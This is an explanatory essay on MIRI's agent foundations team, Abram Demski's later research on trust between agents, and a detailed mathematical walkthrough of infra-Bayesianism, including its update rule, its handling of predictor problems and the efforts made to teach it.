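Saving money is unlikely to have been MIRI's main motive, because fiscal sponsorship would probably have cost it little. The team would have relied on donations restricted to its own work. MIRI could also have afforded to keep the team. According to its 2024 end-of-year update, MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024. It projected reserves of $16 million at the end of the year, enough for just over two years. But MIRI also described its funding position as much more uncertain than in recent years, and it was hiring for communications and governance, so the team did have to compete for money.

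Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, had already used a footnote in the January update to disagree with the change of priorities. She thought MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term was research, and she wanted more technical work that could support regulation, including theoretical frameworks that drew on MIRI's experience in agent foundations. Several readers on the Effective Altruism Forum praised the change. One had hoped for it for some time but wondered whether people hired for their technical skills could do policy work. Another admired the humility it must have taken for people who had devoted their lives to finding a technical solution. When they commented, MIRI had not yet told them that the agent foundations team would leave.

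One objection to the team's departure comes from MIRI's own strategy. A halt to AI development is useful only if people use the extra time, and a theory of how agents reason is an obvious thing to work on. MIRI accepts the general point. Gretta Duleba, its former communications manager, wrote in 2026 on *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that MIRI had never stopped doing technical alignment research, only made it a much smaller part of its work. She explained that MIRI doesn't want to halt AI forever, so it will need a technical solution. So the leaders' doubts were about this particular line of research. The best argument for the split is that an independent team can set its own agenda and apply to funders who dislike MIRI's campaign for a halt.

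### Garrabrant's and Eisenstat's later frameworks

Garrabrant had moved on from logical induction years before he left MIRI, and his later frameworks don't use its prices or traders. The usual model of an agent has a fixed boundary that observations and actions cross. In Cartesian frames (2020), he kept the division between agent and environment but made it depend on how one describes the situation. A frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each state of the environment, and the resulting world in each cell. The same worlds can be arranged in many such tables, each with a different agent. In finite factored sets (2021), he still divided a set of worlds in different ways, but no longer required one of the parts to be an agent. Two coin tosses, for example, have four possible outcomes. The questions "how did the first coin land?" and "how did the second coin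 land?" are factors of this set because their answers together identify exactly one outcome. The history of a question is the smallest set of factors that settles it. "Do the coins match?" needs both factors, while the first coin's result needs only one of them, so the first coin comes earlier in time than the match. Cartesian frames had also dealt with time, but in finite factored sets Garrabrant derived it from how the set is factored.

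The most recent of these frameworks is factored space models, which Garrabrant developed with Eisenstat and four others. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* page lists it among the outputs of a small field that studies how concepts arise. The page also lists Eisenstat's own theory, condensation. *A summary of condensation* describes a concept as something like the packet of information that a word stands for. The way a model of the world divides into such packets often seems arbitrary, and Eisenstat wants to know when it isn't. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), compares the theory to John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, since both are meant to explain how a learner should introduce variables it can't observe directly.

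### Why Demski came to favour infra-Bayesianism

Demski explained his preference in *Job Offering* (2022), an advertisement for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism to a wider audience. He thought logical induction and infra-Bayesianism both solve the realizability problem, but that logical induction, like standard Bayesian theory, can limit an agent's prediction errors without limiting how bad its decisions are. Infra-Bayesianism provides a systematic way to limit bad decisions, which are what matter for safety.

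An agent can predict perfectly and still decide badly. Suppose that every day it chooses between a left door, which pays $1, and a right door, which pays $10. It believes that the right door pays nothing, so it always goes left, and it correctly predicts both its choice and the $1. It never observes anything that contradicts its predictions, but it earns $9 a day less than it could. It would therefore satisfy any limit on its prediction errors while violating a limit on its regret.

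Infra-Bayesian guarantees are about reward. In Kusum's sequence, only the even-numbered bits are predictable. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a hypothesis that gives the rule for the even bits and leaves the odd ones open. If that hypothesis is true and the agent's whole list of hypotheses meets a condition called learnability, the agent will eventually do as well as if it had assumed the hypothesis from the start. It can then bet on the even bits and win nearly every time, whatever the odd bits do. In the doors example, an agent with this kind of guarantee that thinks the right door might pay $10 must eventually try it, because otherwise its losses would never end. In 2022 there was no corresponding result for logical induction. A comment under the advertisement suggested that one might be possible but would face serious obstacles.

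Demski had little invested in infra-Bayesianism when he wrote this. He had worked carefully through the first three posts about it but was still not fluent enough to use it confidently in his own research. He knew logical induction far better, since Garrabrant's group had built on his earlier work.

### Demski's work since 2024

When MIRI closed the team, Demski lost his job. In August 2024, he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not secured a grant. He invited readers to pay him through Patreon, a subscription website, and a commenter calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest subscription level to earn a salary. He also wrote that MIRI had left him burned out on secret research, which he thought was slower because it lacks the feedback that public work gets.

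Demski's main programme was what he calls tiling agents. He studied when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve its safety-relevant properties, or more broadly, when one intelligence can trust another. This is difficult because the agent may have to trust a successor too intelligent for it to predict in detail. The self-trust theorems of logical induction address the related question of when a reasoner can trust its own future prices, so he was still working on a problem that the older framework had partly answered.

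By January 2026, according to his *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he had funding for 2025 and 2026 and was asking for donations for 2027. He had published two papers on trust. The first, written with two people he had mentored, treats actions that modify the agent as a separate class whose effects are certain. In the second, any action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, which is closer to how a real machine works. He was also developing ideas closer to ordinary machine learning, and someone had offered to try experiments based on them. But most of his hope for a formal account of agency and alignment came from Eisenstat's condensation. He did not mention infra-Bayesianism, so his 2022 preference for it over logical induction does not describe his current research.

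### Sunk cost, disagreement or comparative advantage

MIRI's leaders stopped supporting agent foundations, while at least some of the researchers kept working on the same problem with a different formalism. The leaders had also publicly abandoned their 2017 programme after about three years, even though it came from their own ideas and took up their own time, which suggests that past investment did not govern their choices. Agent foundations lasted eleven years at MIRI, more than three of them after the leaders had decided not to expand the team. Reluctance to write off past work might explain why they didn't end it sooner. But a small team also costs little for an organisation with millions in reserve, and the leaders grew more pessimistic during those years.

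The researchers had spent more of their working lives on the subject, but they did not cling to their frameworks. Garrabrant replaced his repeatedly, and Demski publicly preferred a rival framework in which he was still a beginner. A sunk-cost attachment to the problem itself is harder to rule out, because a researcher can change formalisms without ever having to admit that the problem was the wrong one.

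Real disagreement about the research's prospects could produce the same pattern. The leaders said they stopped because there was too little time. Demski argued in August 2024 for continuing, on the grounds that confusion about basic concepts, such as human values, was still holding AI safety back. Both could be right, because a problem may be crucial and also impossible to solve in time. Open Philanthropy's advisers had said in 2016 that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning succeeded quickly, and by 2024 MIRI's leaders thought this was happening. Their change of mind therefore looks like a response to evidence, though that doesn't show they were right about the research.

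Comparative advantage can lead MIRI and Demski to different choices even if they agree on what each kind of work is worth. Suppose everyone agrees that a year of Demski's work on agent foundations is worth 10 units, a year of a policy specialist's work is worth 30, and a year of Demski's work as a newcomer to policy is worth 5. MIRI should then hire the specialist, and Demski should stay with agent foundations if someone else will pay him. Some evidence suggests that people saw it this way. Demski wrote that several people, some of them at MIRI, had told him that it seemed better to do roughly what he had been doing than to switch. The advice from people at MIRI is stronger evidence, because MIRI had just decided not to fund that work.

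Demski's advantage in agent foundations comes from the years he has already spent on it, so it is hard to tell whether he stayed because of a high switching cost or because of the sunk-cost fallacy. He would probably give similar reasons in either case. It would help to know whether anyone offered him equally good work on another subject at the same salary. The grants and donations he has described paid for him to continue his research. There may also be a selection effect, since former colleagues who moved to a different subject would not be publishing new frameworks and would be harder to notice.

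## What does infra-Bayesianism add to ordinary probability?

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and an agent judges each plan by its result under the least favorable distribution in the set. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who published the framework in August 2020, applied such sets to reinforcement learning, where an agent has to revise the set as it receives new information. Revising it consistently requires two extra numbers for each distribution, and much of the framework's unfamiliar mathematics comes from handling them.

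### Credal sets and the worst case

A forecaster with little idea of the chance of rain can use a credal set to put it between 30% and 45%, without claiming that any value in the range is more likely than another. The set is convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. Someone who considers both 30% and 45% possible, and has no view on which is right, has no grounds for ruling out 40%.

A policy is a complete plan of what to do after every possible observation. For each policy, the agent works out the average reward under every distribution in the set and notes the lowest. It then chooses the policy whose lowest average is highest, which is called the maximin rule. Kosoy and Appel use the name Murphy for the imaginary opponent who picks the distribution. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is worth 0.7 in any weather, while going without is worth 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains.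 If the chance of rain is 30% to 45%, going without guarantees an average of only 0.55, so the agent takes the umbrella. If it is 10% to 20%, going without guarantees an average of 0.8, so the agent leaves the umbrella at home.

Sets of probability distributions help with realizability because they can leave part of the world unspecified, such as the remaining bits of a sequence in which only every second bit is predictable. Daniel Filan asked Kosoy on his podcast in March 2021 why a Bayesian couldn't just average over such a set. She replied that the average would be a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the remaining bits too. If those bits follow no computable rule, the predictions may be badly wrong.

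### Why updating each distribution fails

Bayes' rule tells an agent with one distribution how to revise it after an observation, and the obvious extension is to apply the rule to every member of the set. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, use a coin to show what goes wrong. (Diffractor is the name under which Appel posts.)

The agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward. It could be in either of two environments. COPY pays 1 for naming the face that came up and 0 otherwise. REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. When the coin lands heads, it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in. Its four policies have these average rewards:

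| If heads, say | If tails, say | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. If it lands heads, Bayes' rule gives no reason to favor either environment, because heads was equally likely in both. Saying "heads" earns a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers now guarantee only 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

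Breaking ties in favor of the plan would not solve the general problem. Suppose the agent can choose its answer with a trustworthy random device. Under the naive update, it should say "tails" half the time after heads. Judged before the toss, the best policy is to say "tails" three times in four after heads, and always after tails. This guarantees 0.625 overall, while the even split guarantees 0.5. The framework uses only deterministic policies. An agent that wants to randomize must use a random number generator, which counts as part of the environment because it might be biased or an opponent might be able to read it.

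Decision theorists call an agent dynamically consistent if its choice after an observation matches its earlier plan. The naive update isn't consistent because it leaves out the half of the plan in which the coin lands tails. That half contributes 0.5 to the agent's average reward in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so the same bad result on heads leaves the agent with a higher average in COPY.

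### The scale and the offset

An affine measure, or a-measure, keeps track of what the naive update forgets. It has three parts: a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. Neither λ nor b can be negative. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, who programmed a small infra-Bayesian agent, write it as the pair (λμ, b). If f is the reward as a function of what happens, its value under this a-measure is

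λ × (average of f under μ) + b.

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and the value of f under it is the lowest value of f under any of its members. A credal set is the special case where every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

Suppose the agent observes an event. Let L be 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others, and let g be the agent's reward over a whole history. Each a-measure then changes as follows:

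(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λ × average of (1 − L)g under μ).

The first part drops the histories that didn't happen. It does not scale up the ones that remain, so their total weight still reflects how likely the observation was. The second part adds the average reward from the dropped histories to the offset.

In the coin example, both environments start with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. After heads, both have a scale of 0.5, but COPY has an offset of 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS has an offset of 0.25. Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.5. These match the first two rows of the table, and the agent says "tails" as planned.

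The offsets also depend on the agent's policy for the branch that did not occur. If the agent had planned to say "heads" after tails, COPY's offset would be 0 and REVERSE HEADS's offset would still be 0.25. Then "heads" would be the better answer after heads, because it would guarantee 0.25 while "tails" would guarantee 0.

The last step shifts and rescales the whole set so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. In the example, subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.5 changes the guarantees to 0 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", which keeps their order. If the infradistribution has only one member, this step removes the offset and the result is Bayes' rule.

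The dependence on g departs from ordinary probability, since a Bayesian's beliefs after an observation do not depend on her goals. Two infra-Bayesian agents can start with the same set, see the same evidence and end up with different infradistributions because their goals differ. An agent could avoid updating by choosing its whole policy at the start and sticking to it, as Kosoy acknowledged to Filan. The update rule lets an agent reach the same decisions while keeping only a summary of the branches its observations have ruled out.

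### Why the agent does not fear everything

An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis and has an ordinary prior over the hypotheses, so it can avoid the extreme caution of an agent that assumes the worst about everything. Suppose it gives 90% weight to the hypothesis that the chance of rain is between 10% and 20%, and 10% weight to one that allows any chance at all. Going without an umbrella has a worst-case expected value of 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second. Its overall value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72, which beats the umbrella's 0.7. If the agent merged the two hypotheses into one large set, the worst-case value of going without would be 0, and the agent would take the umbrella. The prior over hypotheses can also be written as a single infradistribution, by picking a member from each hypothesis, averaging them using the prior weights,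 and collecting the averages from all possible picks.

Kosoy has explained how an agent can assign probabilities to sets of worlds when it can't assign them to the worlds themselves. She says that the agent's list doesn't include the true environment but probably includes a vaguer description that the true environment satisfies. The agent's designer can begin with a prior that favors simple hypotheses, many of them too hard to compute, and replace each hypothesis with a vaguer version that the agent can handle. This explains where the probabilities might come from, but someone still has to choose the sets well. A set that is too small may leave out the true environment, and one that is too large gives only a very weak guarantee.

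### Predictors and Nirvana

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment's response can depend on an agent's actions but not on its policy, meaning what the agent would do in other circumstances. Newcomb's problem breaks this assumption. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Agents who take only the opaque box leave with $1 million, and those who take both with $1,000.

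Suppose the agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the predictor filled the opaque box. The worst case is then $0 if it takes only the opaque box and $1,000 if it takes both, so a maximin agent takes both. Kosoy and Appel fixed this by adding a rule that an agent who contradicts the prediction goes to Nirvana, a state of infinite reward. An agent that takes only the opaque box now gets either $1 million or Nirvana, so its worst case is $1 million. The worst case for taking both is still $1,000. The rule never conflicts with the agent's observations, because the predictor is never wrong.

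Diffractor and Vanessa described two versions of the device. In one, Nirvana gives infinite reward. This can capture any problem in which the environment depends on the agent's policy, but the mathematics is ugly. In the other, Nirvana gives a reward of 1, the maximum, forever. This is tidier and closer to learning theory, but it covers fewer problems.

By the 2021 interview, Kosoy and Appel had a better explanation. If an infradistribution can be empty, an empty set can represent an impossible event, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention. Contradicting a perfect predictor is impossible, so Nirvana's infinite reward follows without a special rule. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) uses no infinities. Gelb uses contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than 1. The missing part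 is the probability of a logical contradiction. She measures losses instead of rewards, so Murphy picks the contribution with the highest expected loss, and the missing part adds nothing to that loss.

Counterfactual mugging is another example that involves a predictor. The predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The usual theories, causal and evidential decision theory, recommend refusing, because by the time the agent is asked, paying only loses money. Gelb sets the loss at 0 for gaining $10,000, about 0.99 for no change, and 1 for losing $100.

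If the agent pays when asked and the predictor expects this, the agent's average loss is 0.5. If the predictor instead expects a refusal, the agent gets nothing on tails, which adds 0.495 to its average loss. On heads it pays, contradicting the prediction, so that half of the probability disappears and adds no loss. The total is then 0.495, so the worst case for an agent that pays is 0.5. An agent that refuses does worst when the predictor expects the refusal, with a loss of 0.99. So the agent should pay, and an agent that meets the problem repeatedly must learn to pay to keep its regret low.

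The method fails if the agent never tests the predictor's forecast. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the $1 million only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. An agent that would do so should find the box full. But Murphy can choose the environment where the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes and so leaves that one empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it can't contradict the prediction, and no probability disappears. Every policy then has a worst case in which the box is empty, and the agent learns to expect an empty box.

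Kosoy and Appel call the condition that rules out such cases pseudocausality. Roughly, it means that an agent's choices in situations with probability zero cannot affect what happens. Gelb states a theorem that under pseudocausality, the best achievable loss in her model converges to the best achievable loss in the original problem. Kosoy told Filan that the condition can be seen as a matter of fairness, since someone can always invent a problem that punishes a particular kind of agent. That defense would be weak on its own, because functional decision theory, a rival theory that Gelb thinks infra-Bayesianism approximates, handles the transparent boxes correctly. In favor of infra-Bayesian decision theory, Gelb notes that it is defined precisely enough to run as code in an agent that learns.

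A better defence is that the failure disappears over many rounds if the predictor makes mistakes. If it fills the box by mistake 1% of the time, an agent that takes only the full box will sometimes contradict the pessimistic forecast. After 500 rounds, less than 1% of the probability remains on the environment where the predictor always expects the agent to take both. Real predictors make mistakes, so the failure matters little for an agent that plays many rounds, though it can still matter for one that plays only a few.

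### How the apparatus has changed

The 2020 posts generalized the a-measure by allowing the measure to be negative in places, as long as the offset made up the shortfall. These signed measures appeared only in intermediate steps, but readers had to learn to handle them, including the infinite cones of signed measures that the theory adds to every set. In 2021, Kosoy told Filan that she preferred to describe an infradistribution as a rule that gives every reward function an expected value. For an ordinary distribution, this rule is linear. For an infradistribution, it is monotonic, so raising rewards never lowers the value, and concave, so averaging two reward functions never gives less than the average of their values. For example, if the chance of rain is 30% to 45%, a bet that pays 1 on dry weather guarantees 0.55 and one that pays 1 on rain guarantees 0.3. Half of each bet guarantees 0.5,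 more than their average of 0.425. Legendre–Fenchel duality, a standard result in convex analysis, translates between these rules and sets of a-measures.

Kosoy and Appel also worked with narrower classes of infradistribution. A crisp infradistribution is a credal set. An affine infradistribution is a credal set that equations alone can define, such as "the chance of rain is exactly 30%, and nothing is known about the wind". This use of "affine" has little to do with affine measures. In a cohomogeneous infradistribution, the scale and offset of each member that matters add up to 1. Gelb's contributions are of this type. If reward is 1 minus loss, missing probability counts as a reward of 1, so a contribution with total p has scale p and offset 1 − p.

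The coin example doesn't fit this class, because after heads REVERSE HEADS has a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.25. So Gelb's simpler objects can't represent the update that originally motivated the offset, and one reader pointed out that her series doesn't cover updating. Kosoy has also become less attached to the update rule. In a comment under Demski's 2022 job advertisement, she wrote that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice. She also said it was unclear which kind of infradistribution was needed, since cohomogeneous ones seemed to work better than crisp ones for infra-Bayesian physicalism, while her early results on learning pointed to affine ones. A logic built on the framework could benefit from both. She thought some synthesis might be possible but did not know.

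Infra-Bayesian physicalism is the largest extension. Kosoy published it in November 2021 to address naturalised induction, the problem of how an agent should form beliefs about a physical world that contains it. The standard theory gives a learner an input channel and an output channel but includes no physical world. A physicalist hypothesis instead describes the universe and which computations are running in it, and the agent has to find itself among them. Filan (2022) devoted a second interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, to the theory. In the theory's original form, the agent could never regard an extra running computation as bad, a consequence known as the monotonicity principle. Marcus Ogren's non-monotonic version is meant to remove this restriction. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a forum's index of posts on the subject, dates that version to April 2025.

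Someone who learned the framework in 2020 and now reads Gelb would need to make these translations:

| 2020 posts | Gelb's series | What the reader has to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| Signed affine measures | Contributions | Missing probability replaces the offset; negative measures are gone |
| Reward, lowest value | Loss, highest value | Inequalities change direction |
| Crisp infradistribution | Credal set | Only the name, which is the older one |
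| Belief function (from policies to sets) | Law | Mostly the name |
| Nirvana | Contradiction | No infinite reward, so the arithmetic is ordinary |

None of this is hard for someone who understood the original, and one of its two authors later wrote that Nirvana had gone from a weird hack to something the mathematics produces by itself. But what people learned about cones of signed measures is now mostly no longer useful, even to those who stay in the field. Diffractor and Vanessa have added a note to their introduction recommending Gelb's series, since their own notation is obsolete. The note adds that the old posts contain some results found nowhere else, so a newcomer who needs those results has to learn both notations. Vanessa and Diffractor also made their 2020 post *Basic Inframeasure Theory* a mandatory prerequisite for a follow-up with many further results.

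### What older theories already had

nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in a mathematicians' wiki, classes the subject under imprecise probability theory. This is accurate for the crisp version. The philosopher Isaac Levi used sets of probability functions to represent a person's beliefs, and the statistician Peter Walley developed the theory of lower previsions, which are worst-case expected values of the kind that a credal set produces. Kosoy told Filan that she had probably heard only the general idea of imprecise probability when she started.

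The mathematical difference is that halving every reward halves the guaranteed value under a credal set, but may not under a general infradistribution. In the coin example, after heads and rescaling, COPY has an offset of 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS has none, and saying "tails" guarantees 0.5. If the rewards on heads are halved, the guarantee is still 0.5, because COPY's offset still gives 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS now gives 0.5.

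Imprecise probability already had several update rules. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) names three classical ones: Walley's generalised Bayes rule, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. Walley's is essentially the naive update. Dempster's rule, in effect, keeps only the distributions under which the observation was most likely, which does not help with the coin because heads is equally likely in both environments. The geometric rule divides the lowest probability of both seeing heads and getting the reward by the lowest probability of heads, and again gives 0 for both answers. In her comment on Demski's advertisement, Kosoy acknowledged that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published a rule equivalent to the infra-Bayesian one in 1993, expressed as preferences between actions. She saw the main novelty as the combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement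 learning theory, and its consequences for problems with predictors and for physicalism.

Even contributions correspond one to one with the weighted probability measures that other researchers had already studied. The earlier proposal was to minimise the worst weighted regret, whereas infra-Bayesianism maximises the worst weighted reward. In reply to a question under Gelb's post, Kosoy objected that such regret rules work poorly for learning, because an agent in an environment with changing states would need an impractical amount of data to keep its regret low.

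Within reinforcement learning, infra-Bayesianism is closest to the robust Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process gives the probability of each next state for a given current state and action. In the robust version, the agent knows only that these probabilities lie in some set, and it plans for the worst of them. According to *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the index to Gelb's series, crisp supra-MDPs also have a credal set for each transition, and they are connected to stochastic games, with Murphy in effect as the second player. If the robust model lets the worst case vary separately for each state and action, planning in it is essentially the same problem as planning in a crisp supra-MDP.

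Infra-Bayesianism differs from robust control outside the planning problem itself. Aryal and colleagues point out that robust models usually assume an environment that doesn't depend on the agent's policy, whereas infra-Bayesian hypotheses can include predictors of that policy. The infra-Bayesian agent also has a prior over many credal sets and has to learn which of them hold, and Kosoy and others have proved regret bounds for some cases. The agent can also merge many states of a complicated environment into one, use a credal set for whatever it no longer tracks, and still have a guarantee about its performance in the full environment. A specialist in robust control would recognise most of this, but would have to learn offsets, contradictions and physicalism from scratch.

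## How hard is infra-Bayesianism to learn, and what has been done to make it easier?

Learning infra-Bayesianism well enough to teach it takes weeks of full-time work, and many people who tried gave up. Jack Parker and Connall Garrod spent about 400 hours on it between them, or roughly five working weeks each, during a research fellowship in the summer of 2022, with Alex Appel as their mentor. Understanding alone probably takes less time, because some of those hours went into polishing exercises for other learners. Doing research would take more, because the exercises stop at the first major theorem.

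### What a reader needs to know

In 2022, Abram Demski advertised for someone to explain the framework. He wanted a person who could fully understand its mathematics, which he described as mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis, with reinforcement learning theory as a bonus. Parker and Garrod thought only readers with graduate-level mathematics could follow the original posts.

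The posts need this much mathematics because they allow an agent's history to be infinitely long. There are infinitely many such histories, so a probability distribution over them is no longer a list of numbers, and a set of distributions lies in a space with infinitely many dimensions. In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, adamShimi (2021) wrote that he had to go back and forth between twenty Wikipedia pages and still had trouble with the abstractions. He pointed out that most of this mathematics is unnecessary if histories have a maximum length.

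Suppose the only possible outcomes are rain and dry weather. An affine measure is then three numbers: the weight on rain, the weight on dry weather and the offset. A 30% chance of rain is (0.3, 0.7, 0). Halving both weights and adding an offset of 0.25 gives (0.15, 0.35, 0.25). The signed measures of 2020 also allow (−0.1, 0.6, 0.2), because the offset of 0.2 more than cancels the weight of −0.1. A reader who can plot points in three dimensions can draw sets of these measures.

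| Subject | What the 2020 posts use it for | If there are finitely many histories |
|---|---|---|
| Measure theory | Giving weight to sets of endless histories | One number for each history |
| Topology | A condition on the set of histories, called compactness | The condition always holds |
| Functional analysis | Infinite-dimensional spaces of measures | Ordinary linear algebra |
| Convex analysis | Credal sets, and translating between sets and rules for expected value | Still necessary, but easier to picture |
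| Reinforcement learning theory | Regret and learnability | Still necessary |

This shortcut does not help readers check the proofs in the original posts. Shimi wrote that he wasn't sure he understood all of the proofs.

### Readers who gave up

In their 2020 introduction to infra-Bayesianism, Diffractor and Vanessa warned that the posts, like a mathematics textbook, required "a tower of novel concepts" and that nobody could read them in a single sitting. They offered a group reading on a Discord server, where they would answer questions and hoped to find collaborators.

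Demski wrote in his advertisement that several people had told him they "bounced off" the existing posts, and he was tempted to call this a near-universal experience. The replies supported him. One reader had given up after four posts, tried again after seeing the advertisement, and still couldn't say in words what an inframeasure was. Another, who had a mathematics background, had also given up and said it was hard to tell whether the theory was worth the time without already knowing what it was about. A third, looking back at the agent foundations work of 2020, called the sequence a favorite "without actually understanding it". Such praise is some evidence of the authors' reputation and the idea's appeal, but not of the quality of the mathematics.

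These reports come from forum comments, and readers who found the posts easy had less reason to comment. A specialist in convex analysis might have been one of them. But Demski worked carefully through the first three posts and still wasn't fluent.

When Filan interviewed Kosoy in 2022, he told her that many people were putting off the posts because they looked mathematical and the benefit was unclear. She answered that a failure of realizability underlies many problems in alignment. This is a good reason to want such a theory, but readers still don't know what they will be able to do after finishing the fourth post.

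### Volunteers' explanations

Shimi published his account in January 2021, five months after the original posts. He thought the authors were very good at giving intuitions, and blamed the difficulty on the theory's complexity and on links to earlier research that they left implicit or mentioned only briefly. He stated the assumptions behind the work: that AI alignment needs more than experiments, that the extra guarantees must come from a mathematical theory, and that the best candidate is a theory of reinforcement learning. He then followed one line of argument through the posts, leading to problems with predictors. He suggested either a quick read or a careful one, which would take between two hours and a whole afternoon.

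He also noticed places where the posts were harder to follow than necessary. For example, the third post introduces belief functions but never explicitly states that the sets they return are infradistributions, which a reader could spend an hour working out.

Filan (2021) had interviewed Kosoy in March of that year to try to make the sequence easier to follow, though he meant the interview to supplement the posts. One person who replied to Demski thought the interview was the first thing on the subject they hadn't given up on. Readers also organised a group event around it, *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, with half an hour for listening and an hour and a half for discussion.

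### Paid help and exercises in 2022

Several people who replied to Demski's advertisement questioned paying one writer. One suggested a wiki, since forum posts are hard to improve bit by bit and a single writer would have to understand the whole theory before contributing anything. Another proposed bounties, and thought a task taking a few hundred hours might need $50,000 to $100,000. Someone later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire who then produced something, and was told that it had.

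Appel was already writing a "living textbook", which he intended to update whenever he and Kosoy found something new. He kept finding clearer ways to see the theory, and thought he could explain much of it from scratch better than the existing posts did. But he was stuck on the exercises, because he didn't know how hard they were and could find out only if someone worked through all of them, which few people did.

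Through the summer fellowship, Parker, Garrod and Thomas Larsen added definitions, proof sketches and commentary to Appel's problems. The result, *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022), appeared in September 2022. It is for people who want to prove things in the theory, whom Appel thought the existing posts served poorly.

In the first exercises, the reader proves that a curve that bends downwards, like an arch, is the lower edge of all the straight lines that lie on or above it. If the curve also never falls and never rises with a slope steeper than 1, the same is true of the lines. The reader then replaces the numbers on the horizontal axis with reward functions, and the height of the curve with the value an agent gives each one. Each straight line becomes a weighted average plus a constant that can't be negative, which is an affine measure. So any rule that meets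 the conditions must take the lowest value over some set of affine measures, which proves the worst-case reasoning that the 2020 posts assume at the start.

Readers who tried the exercises engaged with them more closely than most readers did with the posts. In the comments on *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, one reader posted answers to most of the problems and was pleased to see worst-case selection appear at the end. Another wrote a complete set of solutions. A third warned that people who had never learned to write proofs might get hopelessly stuck, or think they had proved something when they hadn't. Appel conceded that the theorem was somewhat removed from much of the later work, and promised more exercise sheets.

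Parker and Garrod then spent about 320 more hours making a video series for people who wanted an overview. Four of the videos cover background so that viewers don't have to stop and look things up. Another describes an alignment proposal that Kosoy was revising so quickly that Parker and Garrod expected parts of the video to be out of date by the time people watched it.

Kosoy's own recruitment that year was for people who already knew the mathematics. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli charity on whose board she sat, had a grant from the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme to hire one researcher. *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* (Kosoy, 2022) required applicants to have proved non-trivial original theorems. In September, *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* (Kosoy, 2022) announced $50,000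 for the best substantial contribution to her agenda submitted before October 2023, with a possible job for winners. Kosoy told contestants that she or Appel often answered technical questions on the Discord server. One reader commented on the announcement that they were "far from good enough" to contribute. The prize gave people a reason to learn the theory, but they would have to learn it before they could do the new research the prize was for.

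### The 2023 bounty

In March 2023 an alignment researcher offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. He complained in *$500 Bounty/Contest* that it describes a familiar two-player game in needlessly abstract terms. The players are the agent and Murphy, and the set of environments is convex because Murphy can choose randomly between any two of them.

He wanted a translation of as many of the main definitions and results as possible, with almost none of the measure theory, and he wanted to know which results followed from existing theorems in game theory. He would also accept an explanation of why the translation failed. To set a minimum standard, he entered his own three-paragraph sketch in the contest and would pay only for entries that added something to it. He admitted that $500 probably didn't cover the effort. Four other people added $200, $500,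 $200 and $80, bringing the pool to $1,480.

No entry did exactly what he had asked. He paid 75% of the money, or $1,110, to David Matolcsi for a non-technical account that contained no mathematics. He called it the best conceptual explanation he had seen, because it was the only one that used a way of thinking substantially different from the original's, but it did not connect the ideas to the mathematics. Matolcsi had published a mostly critical review of the framework two months earlier, so he had already learned it. Someone starting from nothing who needed the 200 hours that Parker and Garrod each spent would have earned about $5.50 an hour for the same entry, not counting the time spent writing it.

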